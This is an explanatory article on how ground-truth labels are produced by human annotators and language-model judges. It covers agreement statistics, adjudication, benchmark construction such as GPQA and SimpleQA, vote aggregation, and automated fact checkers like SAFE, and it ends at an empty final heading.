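# Human Annotation and Model Judgement as Sources of Ground-Truth Labels

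## What a ground-truth label is and how agreement between annotators is measured

In machine learning, ground truth means the labels that an evaluation or a training run treats as correct. A label is a short verdict on an item, such as "false" for a claim or "B" for the better of two answers. Ground-truth labels can be wrong, because they record an annotator's judgment. The annotator may be a crowd worker hired online, a trained coder, a subject expert or a language model. Researchers disagree about whose labels should be treated as correct, and about whether every item has a single correct label.

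The most familiar use of such labels is to score a model by counting how many of its answers match them. In training, developers adjust a model so that its outputs move towards the labels, so training on a wrong label pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Developers also use labels to check another judge. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two question-answering systems, used an automatic scorer to decide whether the sources supported each claim. To test the scorer, the researchers gave 100 claims to two outside annotators and required it to match them on at least 70% of the claims, with a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.40. The two annotators matched each other on 94 claims, but the scorer matched them on only 69 and 65, below the 70% threshold.

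A factual label records whether a claim or an answer is true. If a chatbot writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, the correct label is "false", because the tower opened in 1889. A preference label records which of two outputs a person prefers. A reader comparing two short histories of the tower may prefer the livelier one even if it has the wrong date. Her label correctly records her preference, but it should not be treated as a judgement of accuracy.

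How far anyone can check a label depends on the task. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that a developer can run a piece of code or verify a mathematical answer, but for something like the quality of a response, "human judgment defines the correct label". Most factual claims fall between these cases. A claim about the Eiffel Tower, for example, is true or false, but someone still has to look it up and read the source correctly.

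### One claim on its way to a label

Annotation starts with a codebook, the written rules for labelling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner's manual, recommends observable criteria in place of vague words, at least two worked examples for each rating level (including borderline cases), and explicit instructions on what to ignore, such as style. For the claim about the tower, the codebook has to specify which sources count as evidence, whether "opened" means the inauguration or the first day of public admission, and what annotators should do when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Fact-checking projects commonly provide a separate "not enough information" label for such cases.

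Two annotators then label the claim independently, without seeing each other's answers. Both receive the same encyclopaedia passage, which gives 1887 as the year construction began and 1889 as the year of opening. Anna reads the whole passage and marks the claim false. Ben skims, sees "1887" and marks it true. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of the subject, warn that once coders discuss their judgements or settle them by vote, researchers can no longer tell from the data whether other people would reproduce them. For *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), an audit of fact-checking datasets, annotators worked from packets that also left out the existing labels, the models' predictions and any trace of how each item entered the dataset.

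A model judge is a language model that assigns labels or verdicts. It can take Anna's or Ben's place, with the prompt as its codebook. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used a prompt template with seven parts: a role, the topic, a description of the data, the category definitions, the classification rules, the wording of the labels and an instruction to reason step by step. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, used a much simpler prompt, which told the model that it was a content moderation system and asked it to answer True or False on whether a message contained hate speech.

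Next the team computes inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often independent annotators give the same item the same label. The team has to do this before anyone resolves disagreements, because afterwards the labels match by construction. Often only a small subset of a large dataset gets a second annotator, as Artstein and Poesio note, and the team has to use the agreement on that subset to judge how reliable the remaining labels are.

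Anna and Ben disagree, so the claim goes to adjudication, a further review that settles the matter. Practice varies here:

- In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning, a separate annotator re-judged every response on which the two primary annotators had disagreed, following the same steps as they had.
- The makers of *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) had to settle 16.6% of the claims in a task that sorted climate claims by disinformation narrative. Two people who had not annotated did this, each reviewing a claim alone before they discussed it and wrote down their reasons.
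- For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic collection of model answers with factual errors marked, disputes went back to the domain expert who had assigned the original label.

In the last arrangement, the person settling the dispute is an expert, but she is less independent because she is reviewing her own work. The agreement score of 0.92 in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, on whether an answer contained an error, needs similar caution. It compares an expert's label with the verdict of a research assistant who reviewed the finished record, and so started from the expert's label rather than from a blank form like Ben's.

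For the tower, the adjudicator reads the passage, sees that 1887 is the date of construction and enters "false". That is now the ground truth, and the dataset may keep no sign that anyone ever thought otherwise. (Some projects skip the adjudicator and take a majority vote, or store the split itself as a soft label, which records the share of annotators behind each answer.)

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

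Raw agreement, written A_o, is the proportion of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because annotators would agree on some items even if they guessed. The rate of chance agreement depends partly on the number of labels. Two people choosing at random will agree, on average, on half the items if there are two labels and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement also depends on how common each label is, which causes most of the difficulty in comparing studies.

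Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Here A_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rate for each label. It is calculated by multiplying the two annotators' rates for each label and adding up the products. The numerator is the amount by which the observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

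Anna and Ben each label the same 100 claims true or false. Each marks 10 claims false, and 4 of those are the same claims. They therefore disagree on 12 claims (6 that only Anna marked false and 6 that only Ben did), so their raw agreement is 88%. By chance, both would say "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the claims and "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

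Suppose the same two annotators label another 100 claims. Each marks 50 false, and 44 of those are the same claims. They again disagree on 12 claims, so raw agreement is again 88%. But chance agreement is now only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

| | False claims rare | False claims common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say false | 4 | 44 |
| Only Anna says false | 6 | 6 |
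| Only Ben says false | 6 | 6 |
| Both say true | 84 | 44 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Krippendorff's alpha, in the last row, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed within items, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to items at random. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short form of alpha for two annotators and two possible labels, 1 − (n − 1) × d / (t × f), where n is the total number of labels, d is the number of disputed items, and t and f are the numbers of "true" and "false" labels. When false claims are rare, alpha is 1 − (199 × 12) / (180 × 20), or 0.34. When they are common, it is 1 − (199 × 12) / (100 × 100), or 0.76.

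The two coefficients are nearly equal here, and Artstein and Poesio say that they usually are in practice. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, while alpha estimates it from everyone's labels pooled together. Pooling suits the question of whether a different set of annotators would have produced the same data. Alpha also handles more than two annotators and missing labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. This weighting affects the score quite a lot. For one small set of labels from four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 if the labels are ranks and 0.849 if they are numbers on a scale. An alpha for ratings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

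### Why rare labels lower the score

When nearly every claim is true, two annotators can agree on most of the list without looking at it. Anna and Ben would agree on 82% of the claims by chance, which leaves 18 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and they achieve 6 of them. When false claims are common, they would agree on 50% by chance, and they achieve 38 of the remaining 50 points.

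Of the 10 claims that Anna marks false in the rare case, Ben also marks 4 false. In the common case, he marks 44 of her 50 false. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when one label is rare and disputes are few, kappa is approximately the proportion of one annotator's rare labels that the other also assigned. In the rare case here, kappa is 0.33 and the proportion is 0.40. Both are low because Anna and Ben mostly disagree about which claims are false, even though they agree on 88 claims overall.

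In the extreme case, one annotator never uses the rare label. If Ben marks all 100 claims true and Anna marks 90 true, raw agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is also 90% (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1), so kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, found a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one annotator had chosen only the dominant label.

Less extreme cases are common. Nakamura and colleagues had three coders classify 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies. Pairs of coders agreed 88.0% of the time on whether a text was about fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73, and 88.7% of the time on whether a text described Western dysfunction, with an alpha of 0.39. Fewer than 14% of the Western dysfunction labels were positive, while the fiscal policy figures imply that the rarer label made up about a third. This contrast closely matches the worked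 example. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three experts who reviewed records of AI agents at work agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067, because almost every label was "correct".

Researchers who meet this result often also report a coefficient that is less sensitive to the imbalance. *AI scientists* uses PABAK, and *Move Fast* uses Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at one half regardless of how often each label is used, so it gives 0.76 for both columns of the table. That reasonably summarises how seldom Anna and Ben disagree, but it doesn't distinguish a pair who find the same false claims from a pair who mostly don't. Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa because reliability implies being able to tell the categories apart, and indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement when one category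 dominates. They grant that the labels in such a dataset may still be mostly correct, but for someone who wants labels in order to catch false claims, the low kappa is the more useful warning.

The cut-offs for an acceptable score are conventions. Computational linguists have generally treated values above 0.8 as good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, while many medical researchers accept anything above 0.4. Krippendorff himself came to consider 0.8 a low standard. The cut-offs are even less reliable when the sample is small and a label is rare. If Anna and Ben had agreed on 5 false claims instead of 4, while still marking 10 each, raw agreement would have risen by two points and kappa from 0.33 to 0.44. When the label is common, the same two-point rise moves kappa from 0.76 to 0.80.

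### Reliability and validity

All of these numbers measure reliability, meaning whether independent annotators following the same rules produce the same labels. Validity is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to, which for a factual label is the truth of the claim. Omar and colleagues describe agreement as the usual stand-in when there is no ground truth to compare with. Tests of whether a model may replace a human annotator also build on agreement. But agreement does not guarantee validity, because two observers of an event "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong", as Artstein and Poesio put it.

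Suppose a misprint in the passage about the Eiffel Tower had given 1887 as the year of opening. Anna and Ben would both have marked the claim true, agreeing perfectly on a wrong label even though neither had been careless. A bad rule can cause the same problem across a whole dataset. If a codebook required annotators to mark a claim true whenever it came with a citation, alpha would be close to 1, but the labels would show almost nothing about whether the claims were true. Nakamura and colleagues make the general point with keyword counts, which anyone can replicate but which typically miss the concept the researcher cares about.

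*VISTA* (2025), which presents a method for checking claims in dialogue, reports a milder version of the problem. When annotators relabelled an existing dataset, their labels differed from the originals in 26.4% of conversational turns. The paper attributes this to earlier annotators often confusing whether a statement was factually correct with whether it was a verifiable claim at all, rather than an opinion or a hedge. No agreement score would have exposed the confusion, because annotators can apply a confused distinction consistently. Since the new labels could also be wrong, the 26.4% shows that the two sets of labelling rules differ but not which set is right.

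Adjudication closes less of this gap than it could, because in most projects the adjudicator sees only the disputed items. That is 12 claims in either column of the table. The other 88 become ground truth without further review because Anna's and Ben's labels match, even if both labels are wrong.

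## The case for human labels as the standard

People who treat human labels as the standard think that when a model and a careful, qualified person disagree about a label, the person's answer should stand until another qualified person overturns it. They don't claim that annotators are always right. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), which offers a cheaper way to check model judges, builds this view into its definition of a judge's reliability, which is how closely the judge's scores, M(x), track human scores, H(x). Because the human score is the ground truth by definition, correcting a human mistake lowers a judge's measured reliability. This is easier to accept when the label is a matter of judgement, such as the coherence of an essay, than when it is a matter of fact, such as the date of a battle.

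### Meaning, evidence and independence

The first argument is that a label means whatever the people who need it decide it means. The Global Terrorism Database's codebook, for instance, classifies an attack in which a bomb kills a chosen victim as an assassination. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, found that language models without the codebook tended to code such attacks as bombings. Both labels fit the news reports, and "bombing" is wrong only because the researchers decided to count these attacks as assassinations. When Gu and colleagues added definitions to the prompt, accuracy rose on six of nine variables, so a model can apply a meaning once people have written it down. People also have less authority over factual claims, since deciding what "opened" means for the Eiffel Tower doesn't let them choose the date it opened.

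Experts can also use information from outside the text. Anna and Ben had only an encyclopaedia passage, but a historian could check it against newspapers from 1889, and a chemist who doubts a claim can run the reaction. This advantage has shrunk since models gained search tools, and is now mostly limited to unpublished records, physical measurement and professional experience.

Test labels should come from a source independent of the model being tested. If a model has learned the wrong date for a tower and also supplies the label, its wrong answer is marked correct. Using a second model to supply the labels only partly solves this, because models share some of their errors. Human labels aren't fully independent either, since models learn from text that people wrote and can pick up the same misconceptions. But a person can avoid repeating a misconception by checking the evidence.

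### How GPQA and SimpleQA settled their answers

GPQA is a set of very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question and its answer. Another specialist in the same field tried to answer the question and commented on it. The writer then revised it once, and a third specialist tried to answer the revised version. Three people from outside the field also attempted each question, to confirm that it was hard without the right training.

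The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough estimate is two hours of work, or about $200, per question, with 30 minutes for writing it, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three outside attempts. The outsiders, who could earn large bonuses for correct answers, actually spent more than 35 minutes on each question. The whole dataset cost about $120,000, excluding the lead researcher's salary.

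Across all the questions collected, expert checkers gave the same answer as the question's writer 65% of the time. GPQA also reports a review of every expert response, which found that in a quarter of the mismatches the checker had explained their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%, which leaves up to 26% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. The adjustment is reasonable, but a checker who concedes after seeing the answer gives weaker evidence than one who reaches it alone. The "diamond" subset, the one developers mainly use to test models, keeps only the questions that both checkers answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake.

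Some faults remained after checking. In one question about quantum computing, the first checker admitted a careless mistake and praised the question. The second noticed that the wording confused quantum states with quantum channels, but the procedure had no further round of revision, so the wording stayed.

GPQA's makers don't think that such faults make the labels useless. If 74% of the questions have a single correct answer, a model that improves from 40% to 60% has still become better at answering science questions. Above 74%, part of any further gain may come from predicting the writers' mistakes. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that models saturated GPQA in the winter of 2025, leaving little room for higher scores. Gaps between the best models may therefore depend heavily on the remaining doubtful questions.

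SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe a procedure that relied on web sources and on annotators called AI trainers:

1. One trainer wrote a question and answer and linked to a page that supported the answer. The question needed a single answer that would not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" failed, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the trainer had to ask for the city or the company.
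2. The trainer kept the question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses got it wrong.
3. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether the answer was indisputable and would stay the same over time.
4. The researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second trainer objected, or if all the sources came from one website.

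Wei and colleagues do not report the trainers' pay or how long they took to collect the data, but they do report a useful check on the result. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions and matched the reference answer on 94.4% of them. The researchers then read the other 56 responses. The automatic grader had wrongly rejected 15 of them. The third trainer had answered incompletely in 7 cases and had contradicted their own source in 6. The remaining 28 questions had real faults, so Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 3%. Some of these faults were not due to carelessness. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

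The third trainer could only catch errors that they did not make themselves. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so three trainers who agree may all have read the same page. The rule requiring two websites reduces this risk, but one website may have copied the other.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the dataset to 1,000 questions, mostly to remove near-duplicates, rebalance the topics or respect publishers' limits on the use of their sites. In one stage, they checked the answers by comparing the original sources with the findings of several models that could search the web. They corrected what they could and removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions (12%) because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. That is four times the original error estimate, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they had already favoured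 questions that three leading models all got wrong. Such questions are more likely to have bad reference answers, since a model that answers correctly is then marked wrong.

The researchers suspect that the trainers' incentives caused many of the problems. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which suggests that someone had found an easy way to produce questions in bulk. The repair also complicates the case for human labels, because models helped find the conflicts.

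### How several noisy labels make a better one

Many projects can't afford specialists, so they hire several cheaper annotators for each item. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues with spreading this practice in language research. The 2008 study found that pooled judgements from non-experts could match expert quality.

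Suppose three annotators mark a claim true or false, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. For any odd number of annotators n, each right with probability p, the formula is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

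C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k annotators out of n.

| Each annotator is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Majority voting makes labels less accurate when annotators are wrong more often than right, as they may be on a question with a popular but false answer. Hiring more annotators then only makes the wrong label look more reliable.

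The independence assumption matters as much as the 80%. Suppose that a misleading source fools everyone on 10% of the claims, and that annotators make independent mistakes on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is now right 86.9% of the time and a majority of five 89.0%, and adding more annotators cannot raise the figure above 90%.

SimpleQA uses redundancy differently, keeping a question only when two trainers' answers match. If two trainers are each independently right 80% of the time, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. Two wrong answers to an open question such as "what year?" will often differ. If they match one time in ten, the rule keeps 64.4% of the questions, and 99.4% of those have the correct answer. The rule discards more than a third of the questions, including many that one trainer answered correctly. Benchmark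 makers can accept that loss because they choose the questions, but a fact-checker who has to judge a particular claim can't discard it.

A simple vote also counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. It uses a separate table of error rates for each person: how often they say "true" when a claim is true, and how often they say it when the claim is false. Nobody knows the true answers at the start, so the calculation runs in a loop:

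1. Take the majority vote on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers to estimate their error rates, and estimate how common true and false claims are.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

Step 3 multiplies how common an answer is by the chance that each annotator would give the label they gave if that answer were correct. The probability of the answer is proportional to this product. Say true and false claims are equally common, Anna is right 95% of the time, and Ben and a third annotator, Clara, are each right 60% of the time. Anna marks a claim false and the others mark it true. If the claim is false, the chance of these three labels is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.152. If it is true, the chance is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.018. The probability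 that the claim is false is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or 89%, even though Anna was outvoted. An annotator who marks every claim true has no influence on the result, because they would give that label whether or not the claim was true.

If most annotators share a mistake, the loop's first step takes that mistake as the provisional answer, and the loop then lowers the estimated reliability of the one person who got it right. Teams can guard against this by mixing in claims that experts have already settled, but the method then depends on expert labels, which cost more.

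### Models as assistants and as independent annotators

The Terrorism Database study, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in its *Findings* in July 2026, is useful because it covers the database staff's whole job. They first group news reports by attack, then read each group and record variables such as the country, the weapon and the number of people killed.

For the first stage, experts sorted 500 documents from February 2022 into 371 sets. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split long news digests into separate incidents and then compared documents in pairs. On average it recovered 66% of what the experts had grouped together, against 9% for the word-matching software that the database already used. But it reproduced only 203 of the 371 sets exactly, and an error at this stage carries over into every variable that follows.

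In the second stage, experts coded nine variables for 212 sets, sometimes with the model's suggestions on screen and sometimes without. The suggestions cut coding time by 25%, and the experts adopted about 60% of them. They adopted the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only 40% of the time, partly because the instructions left unclear whether "location" meant a region or a village.

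Experts might accept a suggestion simply because it is there. Gu and colleagues therefore also looked at experts who had not seen the suggestions, and found that their answers matched the model's about 55% of the time. That rate did not differ significantly from how often the experts matched one another. This result is more favorable to the models than the phrase "Not Good Independent Annotators" in the paper's full title.

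The models did much worse when the reports didn't contain the information. Eight models correctly answered "not available" in 3% to 39% of those cases and supplied a value in the rest. An expert checking the reports can catch an invented death toll, but in a fully automatic dataset it would look like any other number. The study's newest models date from 2025, and the main tests gave the models no codebook definitions, so a current model with full instructions would probably do better.

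### Careless workers and workers who use chatbots

An obvious objection is that much human labelling comes from crowd workers who earn little and may not be paying attention. Complaints about Amazon's Mechanical Turk, one of the main platforms for such work, predate chatbots. Collecting several labels per item works fairly well against workers who click at random, because their errors are independent and Dawid-Skene gives them little weight. Workers who consult a chatbot are harder to handle. If three of them ask the same chatbot, they submit one opinion three times, and the label is no longer independent of the models.

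*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) is the latest study to measure how often crowd workers use language models to answer surveys. In July and August 2025, the researchers gave 250 people in the United States a short survey about drones and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. The share who appeared to have used a language model for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval ratings above 98%, so high ratings were little protection. The researchers could not confirm who had really used a model, and each condition had only about 50 people, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be explained by chance.

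Some of this AI use is preventable. Xu and Malkin asked one Prolific group to avoid AI and detected no AI use in that group. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful because answer quality fell.

Workers who only mark claims true or false have less reason to use a language model than workers who write about drones, but it is harder to detect when they do. Of the 100 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Their most common clues were suspiciously fast completion and an AI-like writing style, which a true-or-false label can't show.

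Even without chatbots, crowd labels can be a poor standard. Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 US crowd workers 20 texts each from the political science tasks described earlier. The workers agreed with the study's human coders less than the language models did, on both easy and hard tasks. Students may not be a safe substitute. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label how speakers in TED talks expressed feelings and judgements. The students' agreement was low even after a semester of training, and the models' labels came closest to those of a senior researcher. Her labels on 440 sentences served as the gold standard, but no second expert checked them.

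These results undermine the claim that any human label beats a model's. They do much less to undermine the claim that expert labels do, which is what careful defenders argue. At the Terrorism Database, every annotator in the study held at least a master's degree. New staff who sort the news reports attend about eight hours of presentations, then spend an estimated 25 to 40 hours practising on documents from earlier months while a supervisor corrects their work. They start on live reports only when the supervisor is satisfied.

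## The case for letting models label

Few projects can give every annotator 40 hours of supervised practice. Most have to choose between crowd workers, experts who label a small sample, and a model. A model costs little, answers in seconds and applies one codebook to a whole corpus. On many tasks, it also agrees with careful annotators about as often as they agree with one another.

Speed matters most when a label is only useful for a short time. On the social network X, users can ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true, while volunteers write corrections called Community Notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. Volunteers wrote no note on 84.4% of the posts, and when a note did appear, it came a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. This comparison does not measure how often Grok was right.

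### ChatGPT against crowd workers

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, ran what they believed was the first systematic comparison. They gave the same codebook to trained political science students, to workers on Mechanical Turk and to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant to a subject, what topic it covered and what position it took on a US internet law. The 6,183 texts came from four samples:

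| Sample | Texts | ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets on content moderation, 2020–21 | 2,382 | 70% |
| Newspaper articles on content moderation, 2020–21 | 1,606 | 81% |
| Tweets by members of the US Congress, 2017–22 | 1,856 | 83% |
| Tweets on content moderation, January 2023 | 339 | 59% |

The researchers added the last sample because ChatGPT might have memorised older tweets during training.

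Averaged over all the tasks, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. At that rate, labelling all 2.6 million tweets from which the researchers drew their first sample would cost under $8,000, against more than $230,000 for crowd workers. (Neither figure includes writing the codebook or checking the results.)

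Gilardi and colleagues treated the students' labels as the truth, so their study could show ChatGPT beating the crowd workers but not the students. They also measured accuracy only on texts that two students had labelled the same way. The students agreed 79% of the time on average, so this excluded about a fifth of the labels, probably including the hardest. The crowd workers were also a weak comparison. Amazon had classed them as "Masters", but two of them agreed on a label only 56% of the time.

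Nakamura and colleagues confirmed the main result in 2026, finding that models were closer to trained coders than crowd workers were. But all of these labels concern what a text is about, and a model that can recognise a tweet about content moderation may still be unable to tell whether the tweet is true.

### One codebook for the whole corpus

ChatGPT was also consistent. Two runs on the same text gave the same label 91% of the time at the default setting, and 97% of the time when the researchers reduced the randomness of its output. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 79% agreement between students, though they are often set beside it, because two runs of one model are more like one student labelling the same tweet twice than two students working independently.

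Consistency is still valuable. Suppose Anna labels the tweets from 2020 and Ben, who is stricter, labels those from 2021. The dataset will show a change between the two years that never happened. Using a single model with a fixed prompt avoids this problem. It also makes a bad rule cheaper to fix, because researchers can edit the prompt and run the whole corpus again, whereas they would have to retrain human annotators and pay them again.

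On the 2023 tweets, ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance fell to 59% because it kept misclassifying tweets about the suspension of particular users. The prompt contained no examples of such tweets, and this one gap caused errors across the whole category. Someone who checked a sample by hand could quickly find the pattern and fix it, but it would not show up in the model's 97% agreement with itself.

The consistency also disappears when the prompt or the model changes. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) raised GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels on long factual answers from 63% to 78% by changing only the prompt and the method of extracting the model's verdict.

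In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) collected 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing a YouTube video. They gave three models the same prompt and had them judge whether each video's transcript and description supported the claim. All three models agreed on 87.7% of the claims, but the estimated share of unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% to 18.7% depending on the judge's strictness, mostly because GPT-5.2 was more likely to call a claim overstated.

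### Agreement at the human level

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also compared the judges with human annotators. Two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. On two larger samples of about 100 claims, each labelled by one of the annotators, the three models matched the human labels 80.4% to 95.0% of the time. The models therefore agreed with people roughly as well as the people agreed with each other, although the samples were small.

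Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested the same idea on 54 models. The judge's job was to compare a system's answer to a question with a reference answer, and score it 1, 0.5 or 0. Three expert annotators scored the same 1,994 answers, and their average kappa with one another was 0.801. Each model then had to pass two steps:

1. Its scores had to correlate with the average human score at 0.80 or higher. 36 models passed.
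2. Its agreement with the three people had to be at least close to their agreement with one another. The researchers calculated z = (κ_model − μ) / σ, where κ_model is the model's average kappa with the three people, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. They called a model "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1.

The second step is needed because correlation does not measure how harsh a judge is. A judge that always scores 0.3 points below the humans ranks the answers perfectly but almost never gives the right score.

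Twenty-seven models passed, 23 as human-like and 4 as super-consistent, which is a respectable result. But only five of them had a kappa of 0.801 or more, and the lowest had 0.753. The standard deviation is based on just three pairs of people, and the human average shifts slightly depending on which model is in the group. One model failed with a kappa of 0.754, just above the lowest passing score. GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 both failed while several older and smaller models passed, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how it will score answers.

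Han and colleagues leave open what super-consistency means. A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may be filtering out their mistakes, or it may be missing subtleties that they have good reason to disagree about. Passing the test also doesn't settle whether the model may replace human annotators, which depends on stricter tests and on whether its errors coincide with those of other models.

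When a model and a human annotator disagree, the human is sometimes wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges who had to decide whether a passage supported a sentence. An independent judge reviewed cases where they disagreed and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judges, who had sometimes not read the passage carefully.

### How a search-using fact checker works

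The models in *Judge's Verdict* were given the correct answer. Most claims come without one, so an automatic fact checker has to find the evidence itself. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an influential design for such a checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested SAFE and breaks its process into steps. Suppose a chatbot has written: "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. It opened in 1887."

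1. A language model splits the answer into single facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "It opened in 1887" becomes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887."
3. It sets aside facts that have nothing to do with the user's question.
4. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query and reads the short extracts that come back. By default it does this five times.
5. It decides whether the extracts support the fact.

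The opening date gets the label "unsupported", which is weaker than "false". A true statement gets the same label if the search results don't mention it.

The DeepMind team compared SAFE with human ratings of about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE matched the human ratings 72% of the time and was about 20 times cheaper. The team then re-examined a random sample of 100 disagreements and found SAFE correct in 76 of them. If SAFE and the raters were correct whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the raters at most 79%. But nobody reviewed the labels they agreed on, and some of those must be wrong.

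The paper called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and that a real fact-checker would be a fairer comparison. He was right that the comparison was unfair, because the human ratings came from an earlier project, FActScore, whose annotators could consult only preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web.

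Zhao and colleagues gave three annotators full internet access to check 786 facts from biographies, and treated their majority vote as the truth. SAFE matched that vote 84.5% of the time, costing $0.49 and taking almost 29 minutes per biography. Their own checker, BAFE, matched it 89.3% of the time, costing $0.07 and taking 7 minutes. BAFE looks at a Wikipedia page first, then searches Google once for any fact the page doesn't support. SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates, and sometimes returned misleading fragments.

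BAFE also drops SAFE's relevance check. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes the same complaint from the makers of VeriScore, another successor to SAFE, who argued that the check threw out many verifiable claims. VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims.

### Where automated fact checking stands

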